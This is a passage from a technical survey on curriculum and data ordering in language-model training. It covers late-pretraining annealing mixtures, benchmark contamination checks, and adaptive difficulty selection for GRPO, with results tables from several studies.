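A full test would train three models on the same text with the same learning-rate decay. One would get the special data last, one first, and one evenly throughout. If even mixing worked as well as putting the special data last, timing would not explain the gain.

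### Is annealing an easy-to-hard curriculum?

*Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) calls its recipe a curriculum, but the late-stage changes it describes are based on quality and language rather than difficulty. The developers kept only the top 20% of English documents and the top 10% of documents in other languages by quality, and tripled the share of the other languages.

Other late mixtures combine harder and easier material. The OLMo 2 mixture includes bare arithmetic such as 77 × 14 = 1078 alongside scientific papers. Annealing also tends not to meet the 2009 definition of a curriculum, because a typical late stage narrows the mixture and cuts back on ordinary web pages.

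The growth in sequence length is closer to an easy-to-hard schedule, but Meta said it left long sequences until late in Llama 3's training because of the computation attention requires.

The Olmo 3 developers compared data mixtures for late training that emphasized different subjects. A mixture dominated by mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science. A mixture dominated by general question answering scored 27.5 and 78.1, and the final mixture scored 57.3 and 77.4. Each mixture mainly helped with the skills it contained, which would be hard to explain if the benefit came from difficulty alone.

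### Late data that resembles the tests

Some of the gain comes from training on text in the same format as the benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint with the same learning-rate decay. The only difference was that 7% of one model's data was instructions with answers.

| Test | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
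| Harder science questions | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a text | 63.2 | 57.8 |

They point out that the MMLU gain is large enough to reorder public leaderboards. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain reflects new knowledge and how much reflects practice at answering questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) explicitly states that its developers added instruction-like data so that their models would be familiar with the kind of task in the evaluation.

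The OLMo 2 developers built some of their mathematics data from GSM8K's training problems, 7,924 copies with the numbers changed, and rewritten versions. Training on 576 million tokens, a third of them mathematics, raised accuracy on the GSM8K sample from 28.5% to 63.5%. Accuracy depended heavily on how closely the data matched the form of the test. In another experiment, with millions of similar problems, accuracy was 25.0% when the solutions were written as annotated code and 65.5% when they were rewritten in ordinary language.

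The finished seven-billion-parameter model gained 43 points on GSM8K during mid-training. It gained three to four points on each of two tests that the developers had not used while designing the recipe, and these smaller gains are a better guide to general improvement.

Actual test questions can also get into the data. The Olmo 3 developers concentrated their search on the mid-training mixture because earlier studies suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Their program removes documents that share enough word sequences with any part of a benchmark. Searches by other developers have found different amounts:

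- *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model for formal proofs, reports 29 of 2,137 evaluation problems in its mid-training data before filtering.
- *MidTool* (2026) reports fewer than 20 suspected matches in a mixture for training tool use, all of them false alarms on inspection.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers data for the stages after pretraining. A search that also looked for paraphrases removed 20,671 samples, only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

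Searches for shared wording miss paraphrases, so the low counts put an upper limit on copied text but not on similar text. Removing copies also leaves close imitations in the data. Olmo 3's developers generated 100 new problems resembling each of 7,500 training problems from a mathematics benchmark, and this data raised the score on that benchmark by 13.2 points in a short test.

### What widespread use can show

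Many independent teams now change their data near the end of pretraining, and because long runs are expensive, they have a strong reason to drop steps that do not help. That is fair evidence that the changes, taken together, raise benchmark scores. Data quality, subject, format and learning rate usually change at the same time, so it is unclear which of them are responsible.

Developers also choose their recipes using the scores they later report. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes testing ten data mixtures for late training while monitoring GSM8K. The Olmo 3 team ran 80 short tests on 25 sources of mathematics data, and for several of its sources made the fairer comparison with a run on web pages alone. Reports rarely describe mixtures that failed, so the cosine result from Li and colleagues is unusually informative.

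The gains may also shrink as models get larger. Meta tested annealing on the training problems of GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark. Scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

### Curricula in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, some developers order problems by difficulty. Yang and colleagues class curricula as exploration methods, which help a learner find successful attempts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gave that reason for the schedule it used for Kimi k1.5 in 2025. It reported that the model rarely solved very hard problems early in training, so attempts at them wasted computation.

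Moonshot began with easier problems and moved to harder ones, using difficulty labels that came with the data. It then switched to sampling a problem more often the lower the model's success rate on it. In a separate comparison, a model that warmed up on the full range of mathematics problems and then trained only on hard ones did clearly better than a model trained with uniform sampling. The first model also trained on more hard problems, so the gain may come from the mix of problems rather than their order. A run on the same problems in shuffled order would have shown whether the order mattered.

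NVIDIA's 2025 report on its Llama-Nemotron models describes a similar schedule. An earlier model attempted each problem eight times, and the developers dropped those it solved at least three quarters of the time. They sorted the rest by success rate and built batches of gradually increasing difficulty. Dropping the easy problems also changed the training data, so the benefit of the full recipe cannot be credited to order alone.

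The K2-Horizon recipes divide training by subject instead. For the largest model, the developers trained five specialists in parallel, in areas such as search and tool use, and merged their weights, so the subjects had no order. For two smaller models, they trained on mathematics before code, and found that this worked better than starting code training straight after mid-training. However, the version trained on mathematics had also had more reinforcement learning, which could explain the difference by itself.

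When the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, trained on mathematics starting from a late mid-training checkpoint, its answers lost their variety, which left reinforcement learning with few distinct answers to compare. The developers therefore trained it on mathematics, code, mathematics and code, in that order.

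## Adaptive difficulty in reinforcement learning of language models

The smallest K2-Horizon model had trouble because GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem. Several research groups therefore measure or predict how often the current model solves each training problem, and favour those it solves about half the time.

### Why GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures

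Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model solves the problem with probability p. The average reward is then p. A correct attempt lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance of the reward is

p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at p = 0.5.

GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts in a group, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

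| Success rate p | Reward variance | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 1%, GRPO learns nothing from about 12 groups in every 13, and the same holds at 99%.

The success rate also affects the average size of the update. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that the average gradient from one problem is

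√(p(1 − p))·(g₊ − g₋)

The average update on a problem is √(p(1 − p))(g₊ − g₋), where p is the probability that the model's attempt is correct, g₊ is the average direction that makes its correct attempts more likely, and g₋ is the same for its wrong ones. Correct attempts occur with probability p and score (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and the product of the two is √(p(1 − p)). For wrong attempts, the product is −√(p(1 − p)). Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that g₊ − g₋ also varies between problems, so a success rate of one half does not guarantee a large update.

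In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) analysed reinforcement learning methods that subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. They showed that the improvement from one update has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. They call p(1 − p) the problem's learnability. They found that this link disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the success scores +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With four successes, the scores are +1 and −1. The squared scores add up to eight in any group of eight that contains both successes and failures, so all such groups have the same total weight.

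These results concern the size of a single update. They do not show whether what the model learns from it transfers to other problems, or which training problems produce the best final model.

### Why difficulty scores go stale

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) measured how quickly success rates go out of date as a model trains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using ordinary GRPO. At 14 checkpoints, the model attempted the same 1,495 training problems 32 times each.

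The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. At the start, 270 problems had medium success rates, between 37.5% and 62.5%. At the end, 160 problems were in that range, and only 56 of them had started there.

Some of this movement is noise. If the model solves a problem half the time, a success rate measured from 32 attempts has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. When Li and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 12.5 points, 53% of the problems still changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse. When they ignored changes smaller than 25 points, only 5% did.

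The ranking of the problems changed much less than their success rates, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last checkpoints. A fixed easy-to-hard order can therefore use old scores, because it needs only the ranking, but a method that targets a particular success rate needs current ones. In a separate run with a fixed order, 500 problems scheduled for step 5,500 had an average success rate of 40% before training and 56% when the model reached them.

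### Measuring the success rate before each update

Foster and colleagues avoid stale scores by measuring difficulty just before they use it:

1. Draw a random pool of problems, usually four times as many as the update needs.
2. Have the current model attempt each one eight times.
3. Estimate p from the attempts and score each problem by p(1 − p).
4. Train on the problems with the highest scores.

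They added these steps to GRPO and to two related methods, PPO and VinePPO. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, and VinePPO estimates it with extra attempts that start partway through an answer. The table compares each method with and without the selection.

| Method | Training data | Final accuracy without selection | Final accuracy with selection | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
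| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | 57,000 mixed mathematics problems | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The gains in final accuracy are modest but consistent. The speed-ups are measured in training steps, and each step takes longer because the model also attempts problems that the selection rejects. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so 2.5 times fewer steps means about half the training time. VinePPO already generates many attempts per problem, and its steps took only 2.5% longer.

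Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, set limits on the success rate of problems instead of ranking them. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the training program discards any problem whose success rate falls outside the limits and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. They tested this on a three-billion-parameter model that averaged 20.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning.

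| Problems kept, by success rate | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3% |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4% |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9% |
| A limit on one side only (six versions) | 23.8% to 25.9% |

The scores rise steadily as the limits tighten until they reach 30–70%, as the variance argument predicts. The results for one-sided limits don't fit that argument. Discarding only the problems that the model always failed lowered the score to 24.9%, although GRPO should learn almost nothing from them. Bae and colleagues also rewarded answer format and language, which may have made those problems useful. Or the drop may be noise. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, each of the 30 questions was worth 3.3 points of the smaller model's score, so its largest gain there, 10 points, came from three questions.

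Limits of 30–70% raised the average of a seven-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 41.8%. For the smaller model, filtering the problems once before training helped less than filtering them online with the same limits. The model scored 26.3% when the problems were filtered by its own initial success rates, 28.4% when they were filtered by a stronger model's, and 29.8% with the online filter. The tightest limits, 40–60%, needed the fewest updates but could take longer overall because the model had to attempt many more problems to fill each batch.

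The filter also produces an easy-to-hard order without anyone specifying one. Bae and colleagues tested the initial and final models on the selected batches. Later batches were harder for both, while the model in training kept failing about half of its attempts.

### Predicting which problems will be useful

Measuring every candidate takes a lot of computation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, learn instead which groups of problems are currently useful. They divide the training set into categories, such as difficulty levels, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. The payoff from a category is the average absolute GRPO score of its attempts, which equals 2√(p(1 − p)) for a problem with success rate p. After each update, the estimate Q for a category moves towards the latest payoff:

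new Q = α·payoff + (1 − α)·old Q

The training program samples categories in proportion to e^(Q/τ), where a lower τ concentrates training on the category with the highest Q. If the model solves the problems in three categories 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their Q values are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. With τ = 0.5, the middle category supplies 53% of the problems and the others 24% each.

Averaging the scores of individual attempts also helps when a category mixes problems the model always solves with problems it never solves. If the category is split evenly between the two, its average success rate is 50%, but its payoff is zero.

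Chen and colleagues trained models on the three easiest levels of three puzzles and tested them on a fourth, harder level. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In Zebra, it uses a list of clues to work out which properties belong to which house. In ARC-1D, it infers a rule from three examples. The table gives the percent accuracy on the harder level.

| Model | Puzzle | Random order | Easy to hard | Self-Evolving Curriculum |
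|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Countdown | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | Zebra | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| 3 billion parameters | ARC-1D | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | Countdown | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | Zebra | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | ARC-1D | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |

The bandit clearly helped the smaller model with problems harder than any it had trained on. With the larger model, random order was better on two of the three puzzles. On Countdown, a strict easy-to-hard order did badly with both models, and a hard-to-easy order also did much worse than random order. The bandit started with easier problems and moved to harder ones, but it also changed how often each level appeared, so these results do not isolate the effect of order.

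Categories help little when a collection has millions of varied problems, most of which the model will never see twice. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead train a second, small language model, the selector, to read a problem and predict √(p(1 − p)). They train it on the main model's latest results, so its predictions stay current as the main model improves. For each slot in a batch, the selector scores a random set of candidates and usually picks the highest. Occasionally it picks one at random, so that it also learns about other kinds of problem. The main model attempts only the problems the selector picks.

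Tests of the Goldilocks method used OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than three million problems. Ordinary GRPO used all eight processors for training, while Goldilocks gave one to the selector and trained with a batch one eighth smaller.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Goldilocks | Fewer steps to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
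| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

Goldilocks gained 2.7 to 4.3 points on every model, and because the runs were long, the gains are unlikely to be only an early lead. Prompt Curriculum Learning, a similar method, did much worse, finishing below ordinary GRPO on four of the five models. It also trains a predictor, which estimates the success rate itself, and it picks problems near a target rate. The variance argument supports both methods, so it does not guarantee that a method built on it will work.

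### E2H Reasoner

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, returned to schedules fixed in advance. Their method, E2H Reasoner, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. It divides problems into four levels and changes the share of each level gradually, so that no level arrives or disappears all at once. They used three main tasks:

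- **Blocksworld:** plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, with training plans of one, two, four or six moves and test plans of eight.
- **Countdown:** reach a target with two to five numbers in training and six in the extra test.
- **MATH:** solve competition problems, with levels 1 to 4 in training and level 5 in the extra test.

The cosine schedule has no settings to tune. With the levels numbered k = 0 to 3, the weight of level k is

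α·(3 − k) + (1 − α)·k, with α = ½·(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The Gaussian schedule moves a bell-shaped window along the levels, and the weight of level k is

exp(−(x − k)²/(2σ²)), with x = 3·(t/T)^β

A smaller σ narrows the window, so training is more like a sequence of separate stages. A smaller β moves the window away from the easy levels sooner. The table shows the percentage of problems from each level, from easiest to hardest.

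| Point in training | Cosine | Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50, 33, 17, 0 | 69, 29, 2, 0 | 88, 12, 0, 0 |
| After a quarter | 43, 31, 19, 7 | 1, 18, 54, 27 | 1, 49, 49, 1 |
| End | 0, 17, 33, 50 | 0, 2, 29, 69 | 0, 0, 12, 88 |

The next table gives accuracy in percent on the hardest training level for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Balanced sampling draws equally from all four levels throughout training. Every trained model received the same number of GRPO steps.

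| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hardest level only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Balanced sampling | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level after another | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

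On Blocksworld, the model learned nothing from training on the hardest level alone. Training on the two or three hardest levels together also left it at 0% on six-move plans. It began to solve them only when Parashar and colleagues added one-move plans, where the model chooses one of four actions, so even a random guess often earns a reward. The gain came from the mix of levels, since balanced sampling has no order. On Countdown, adding the easier levels did not improve accuracy on the hardest one.

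The need for easy problems also depends on the model. A version with three billion parameters initially solved 1% of six-move plans. After training on the hardest level alone, it solved 72.4%, compared with about 38% with balanced sampling and 53.3% with the best Gaussian schedule. At a 1% success rate, about one in 13 groups of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which may have been enough to get learning started.

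The best schedule beat balanced sampling on the hardest level of all three tasks. It also raised accuracy on problems harder than any in training, from 9.2% to 19.2% on Countdown with six numbers and by about two points on each of the other two tasks. However, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three Gaussian settings for each task, which can inflate the gains, because the best of three equally good runs lies, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above their mean. The 23-point gain on Countdown's hardest training level is too large to explain this way. The 6.6-point gain on Blocksworld is much less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same balanced baseline as 21.1% instead of 26.3%. The other two Gaussian settings fell far below balanced sampling on Blocksworld, and one fell slightly below it on Countdown.

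The Gaussian schedules also change the mix of problems. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the model trained on 1,628 problems from the easiest level and 4,595 from the third, instead of 3,200 from each, so its gains could come partly from the mix. The cosine schedule tests order more cleanly because it draws 3,200 problems from each level over the whole run, as balanced sampling does. In tests by Parashar and colleagues, it helped all three models on MATH, by 1.3 to 12.3 points on the hardest training level. On Blocksworld, it reduced two of the three models to 0% and raised the third from about 38% to 52%. Parashar and colleagues suggest that too much time on easy problems taught the models shortcuts that fail on hard ones. Order therefore has an effect, but it can help or hurt, and Mordig and colleagues reported a negative result for easy-to-hard schedules.

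Parashar and colleagues also offer a theorem saying when a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training on the hard task. Suppose the last of K stages needs M samples and each earlier stage needs c times fewer than the next. The whole curriculum then needs at most

M·(1 + 1/c + 1/c² + … + 1/c^(K−1))

The paper assumes, but does not prove, that training directly on the hard task needs m·M samples, with m greater than 1. The curriculum is more efficient if it needs fewer samples than that, so the conclusion depends on m. In the paper's example, with K = 3, c = 1.96 and m = 1.8, the curriculum needs 1.77M samples and direct training 1.8M, a saving of under 2%. The guarantee also allows for an error that grows with the difference between the earlier stages and the final task.

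The claim that curricula are 2.5 to 3 times more sample-efficient in practice is based on counting only problems from the hardest level, although every run used 12,800 problems in total.

### Whether to stay at medium difficulty

If GRPO learns most from problems that the model solves half the time, training should stay at that difficulty as the model improves. Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the problem counted towards the update only if the number of correct answers fell within the current band. One version kept a medium band of three to five correct answers throughout training. A staged version started at five to seven and lowered both ends of the band by one whenever accuracy on a set of held-out training problems stopped improving, ending at one to three.

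The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, averaged over three random seeds. The model scored 61.4% before training.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% ± 0.26 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22% ± 0.22 |
| Medium band throughout | 64.49% ± 0.24 |
| Staged, at the end of the two-to-four band | 65.91% ± 0.77 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the one-to-three band | 64.05% ± 0.53 |

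Staying at medium difficulty did no better than ordinary GRPO. Moving to moderately harder problems added 1.4 percentage points over the fixed medium band, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions, but moving to even harder problems erased that gain. Both the gain and the loss occurred with every seed. Accuracy on held-out problems from the hardest band also fell, from 52% to 45% with the first seed, so the loss does not look like simple forgetting of easy problems.

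Checkpoint selection makes the staged result more credible. For the first three rows, Li and colleagues reported the highest test score at any point in the run, which favours those conditions, but they chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test set. However, the staged version had a slightly smaller pool of training problems. They also did not train a model on the two-to-four band from the start, so it is unclear whether the earlier stages were necessary.

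The fixed easy-to-hard order, though based on outdated scores, beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.8 points with every seed. Both conditions used the same 7,473 problems, which suggests that the order itself had a small effect. All these results come from one small model and one set of fairly easy problems.

The medium band may also have done badly because many updates in this experiment used fewer than the full eight problems. Li and colleagues did not replace the problems they discarded, whereas Bae and colleagues refilled each batch.

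### Problems the model never solves

None of these methods can start on a problem with a success rate of zero, because every group of attempts fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address such problems with a curriculum of three rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the number of attempts before the first success sets the problem's difficulty.
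2. The model trains on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems that it solves only rarely or not at all.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty, which always includes the unsolved problems.

They used this procedure on five models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured the share of test problems that each solved at least once in 256 attempts. Earlier research had found that ordinary reinforcement learning often raises accuracy on the first attempt but not this share, suggesting that it only makes the model's existing solutions more likely. On average, the three-round curriculum raised the share by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the number of unsolved test problems fell from 538 to 350, since the models solved 226 of the original 538 but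 failed on 38 that they had solved before.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the curriculum extends reasoning beyond the base model's limits. However, some of the newly solved problems may be ones that the base model could already solve very occasionally, even if it failed all 256 attempts. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and at a 1% success rate the chance is 8%.

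The evidence for the curriculum itself is weaker still. The worked solutions add information that ordinary reinforcement learning lacked, and Cai and colleagues did not test the solutions and the rounds separately. The difficulty ranges do not run consistently from easy to hard. One model trained only on unsolved problems in the first round and on all levels in the third. Another, Qwen3-8B, used the same range in every round, and it solved more problems with ordinary reinforcement learning than with the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. Like methods that reveal the opening of a known solution, the procedure needs a stronger model or a person who can already solve the problems.

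## Head-to-head tests of order in language-model post-training

Most of the methods in the previous section changed which problems a model trained on as well as their order. Several studies, most from 2026, test order more directly in post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a pretrained model by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. They fix the pool of problems and the training budget and change the schedule. Most find no reliable gain from training from easy to hard, but one finds a very large effect from a different order.

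### Five schedules on synthetic problems

Mordig and colleagues generated three kinds of problem whose difficulty they could set exactly. In chain problems, each person's quantity depends on the previous person's ("Bob has four fewer marbles than Ann"), and difficulty is the number of steps. In sum problems, the model adds up everyone's quantities, and difficulty is the number of quantities. The third kind was the knights-and-knaves puzzle. They trained models on the lower difficulty levels and tested them on both lower and higher ones.

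The study compared five schedules with the same number of updates:

- uniform sampling from all training levels
- one level at a time, from easiest to hardest
- one level at a time, from hardest to easiest
- the easiest level first, with harder levels added later
- the hardest level first, with easier levels added later

The table gives accuracy in percent after GRPO, averaged over all levels harder than any in training. These harder levels were chains of 6 to 18 steps and sums of 11 to 19 quantities.

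| Problems | Model | Before training | Uniform sampling | One level at a time, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8 | 44 | 45 |
| Chains | Llama, 3 billion | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| Chains | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| Chains | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 77 | 82 | 83 |
| Sums | Llama, 1 billion | 1 | 69 | 69 |
| Sums | Llama, 3 billion | 11 | 90 | 88 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 5 to 79 points, but accuracy under the two orders never differed by more than about two. With 128 test problems per level, the standard error of these differences is between one and two points. Mordig and colleagues also found no consistently best schedule among the others they tested, or when they used PPO or supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning sometimes left models worse on the harder sums and puzzles than before training. The schedule had little effect on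 the length of the models' answers.

The schedules differ in their mix of difficulty levels as well as their order. On the chain problems, the easiest-first schedule devoted a third of its training to the hardest level because it repeated the last phase, while the schedule that gradually added harder levels devoted about 7% to it. Neither the order nor this large change in the mix made a consistent difference.

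The study has three weaknesses. Its error bars come from resampling the test answers rather than repeated training runs. GRPO training on the logic puzzles lasted only about 40 batches, which may be too short for any schedule to show an effect. Mordig and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every schedule instead of tuning it for each.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that uniform sampling beat training in stages from easy to hard. They pretrained a model with 107 million parameters on invented stories about people and objects, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then gave it 220,000 GRPO tasks, either in one mixed stage or in three or six stages of rising difficulty. The mixed stage did best and the six-stage schedule worst, whether difficulty meant more events to track or more distracting ones. Zhu and colleagues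 attribute this to forgetting and to the model having to adapt at every switch. The gap between one stage and three exceeded the test's sampling error, but they trained only one model per schedule.

### Ten measures of difficulty

The problems in both studies had difficulty built in. Jia and colleagues instead asked whether the answer depends on how difficulty is measured. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems for three epochs, sorting the problems by ten measures in both directions:

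- the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the notation and the difficulty of understanding the question, as rated by a larger model
- the model's success rate p over repeated attempts, and its variability, p(1 − p)
- two versions of perplexity and two of entropy, all measured on answers the model wrote itself
- the gap between the model's first and second choice of token, a measure of confidence

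They call an order "forward" if it runs from low values to high. For the confidence gap, the "reverse" order therefore starts with the problems on which the model is most confident, which most people would call easy. The "reverse" order for the success rate probably also starts with the easy problems.

Each of the five tests had 512 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is

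√(0.5 × 0.5 / 512) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

and the standard error of a difference between two such models is about 3.1. A difference therefore has to exceed about six points to stand out at two standard errors, or about five where accuracy is near 20%. The bar is somewhat lower if both models answered the same questions. It is higher if repeated training runs give different results, and Jia and colleagues report no repeats.

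There are 145 usable comparisons between the forward and reverse orders, excluding one measure whose Mistral results largely duplicate another's. Only 14 differences exceed two standard errors, and about seven would be expected by chance. Of the 14, seven favour the forward order and seven the reverse.

Comparisons with the shuffled baseline are less reliable, because each model has only one baseline run. For Mistral, 17 of 18 orders scored above the baseline on simple word problems, and 17 of 18 scored below it on harder competition problems, with one tie. Opposite orders scored above or below the baseline together, so the direction of sorting cannot explain these differences. A baseline run that happened to score low on the simple problems and high on the harder ones would produce the same pattern.

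Jia and colleagues also ran versions that divided the problems into thirds by difficulty and shuffled the problems within each third. The next table shows Llama's accuracy on GSM8K for the two measures with the largest gaps between directions. The shuffled baseline scored 62.5%.

| Measure | Sorting | Low values first | High values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | Strict | 60.4% | 70.9% |
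| Reasoning steps | In thirds | 64.3% | 69.9% |
| Entropy of the next token | Strict | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| Entropy of the next token | In thirds | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The 13-point gap for entropy almost disappeared with the coarser sorting, so it was probably luck or a side effect of the exact sequence. Starting with the longest problems still helped, though only about half as much. This is one of the best-supported results in the study, and it favours training on the hardest problems first. Gemma, however, did slightly better on all five tests with the shortest third first.

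The study's general advice is also hard to apply because it is inconsistent. In its introduction, the study recommends the forward order for strong models on simple tasks and the reverse order for weak models or hard tasks. But in discussing its first set of results, it says the reverse order does better on simple datasets and the forward order on hard ones.

Jia and colleagues also separately trained Llama on only one third of the problems at a time. For four of the five measures they tried, the middle third generally gave the best results. This is a composition effect. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such effects depend on the amount of data. Removing hard examples improved results with small fine-tuning sets and worsened them with large ones.

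### Relative Transfer

Ding and Ye looked for a property of the task that would predict whether a curriculum works. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, on iGSM (a set of synthetic arithmetic word problems) and on programming problems. One schedule went from easy to hard, one drew problems at random, and one took half its examples from the easy-to-hard schedule and half at random. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of these schedules and of their own adaptive schedule.

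| Task | Test problems | Easy to hard | Half and half | Random | Adaptive | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| iGSM | 200 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 | 4.8 |
| Code | 200 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.9 | 4.9 |

A different fixed schedule came first on each task, but only the lead of easy-to-hard over random order on Sudoku exceeds two standard errors. The other two winners lead by less than one standard error. A single pass over 200 problems would give scores in multiples of half a point. Some scores are not, so they may be averages over several runs, which would make the standard errors somewhat smaller.

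Their explanation builds on the formula for how an update on one difficulty level changes the loss on another. Relative Transfer compares the effect on level i of training on level j with the effect of training on level i itself:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)

If the gradient is (1, 0) on easy problems and (2, 1) on hard ones, their dot product is 2. The dot product of the easy gradient with itself is 1, so Re(easy, hard) is 2, and an update on hard problems lowers the loss on easy ones twice as much as an update on easy problems would. In the other direction, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If the hard gradient were (0.2, 2) instead, Re(easy, hard) would be 0.2, and training on hard problems alone would do little to lower the loss on easy ones.

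The strong carry-over from hard to easy puzzles on Sudoku fits the result that a strict easy-to-hard schedule did best only there. But three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the differences on two of them are within sampling error. In addition, the formula describes a small step of plain gradient descent, while the experiments used an optimizer that rescales each update. A low but positive ratio predicts only slower improvement on easy problems, not forgetting.

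The adaptive schedule recalculates the ratios every 25 steps from eight examples per level:

1. Find the earlier levels that gain little from training on the current one, meaning a ratio below 0.5.
2. Average their ratios. The lower the average, the smaller the share of training that stays on the current level.
3. Divide the rest among those earlier levels, with more going to the ones with the lowest ratios.
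4. If a harder level has a ratio above 0.85, move some of the current level's share to it.

Suppose the model is on level 4, and the ratios for levels 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Level 3 needs no extra practice. With illustrative settings for the two curves that convert ratios into shares, 73% of the training might go to level 4, 20% to level 1 and 7% to level 2.

This schedule scored highest on all three tasks. Its lead over the best fixed schedule was within two standard errors for the small model, but larger for some others. With the three-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 87.5% on iGSM against 67.3% for the best fixed schedule, a gap far larger than test sampling could explain. But the schedule also changes how often the model sees each level, so these gains can't be attributed to order alone.

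### Fine-tuning a model that can already reason

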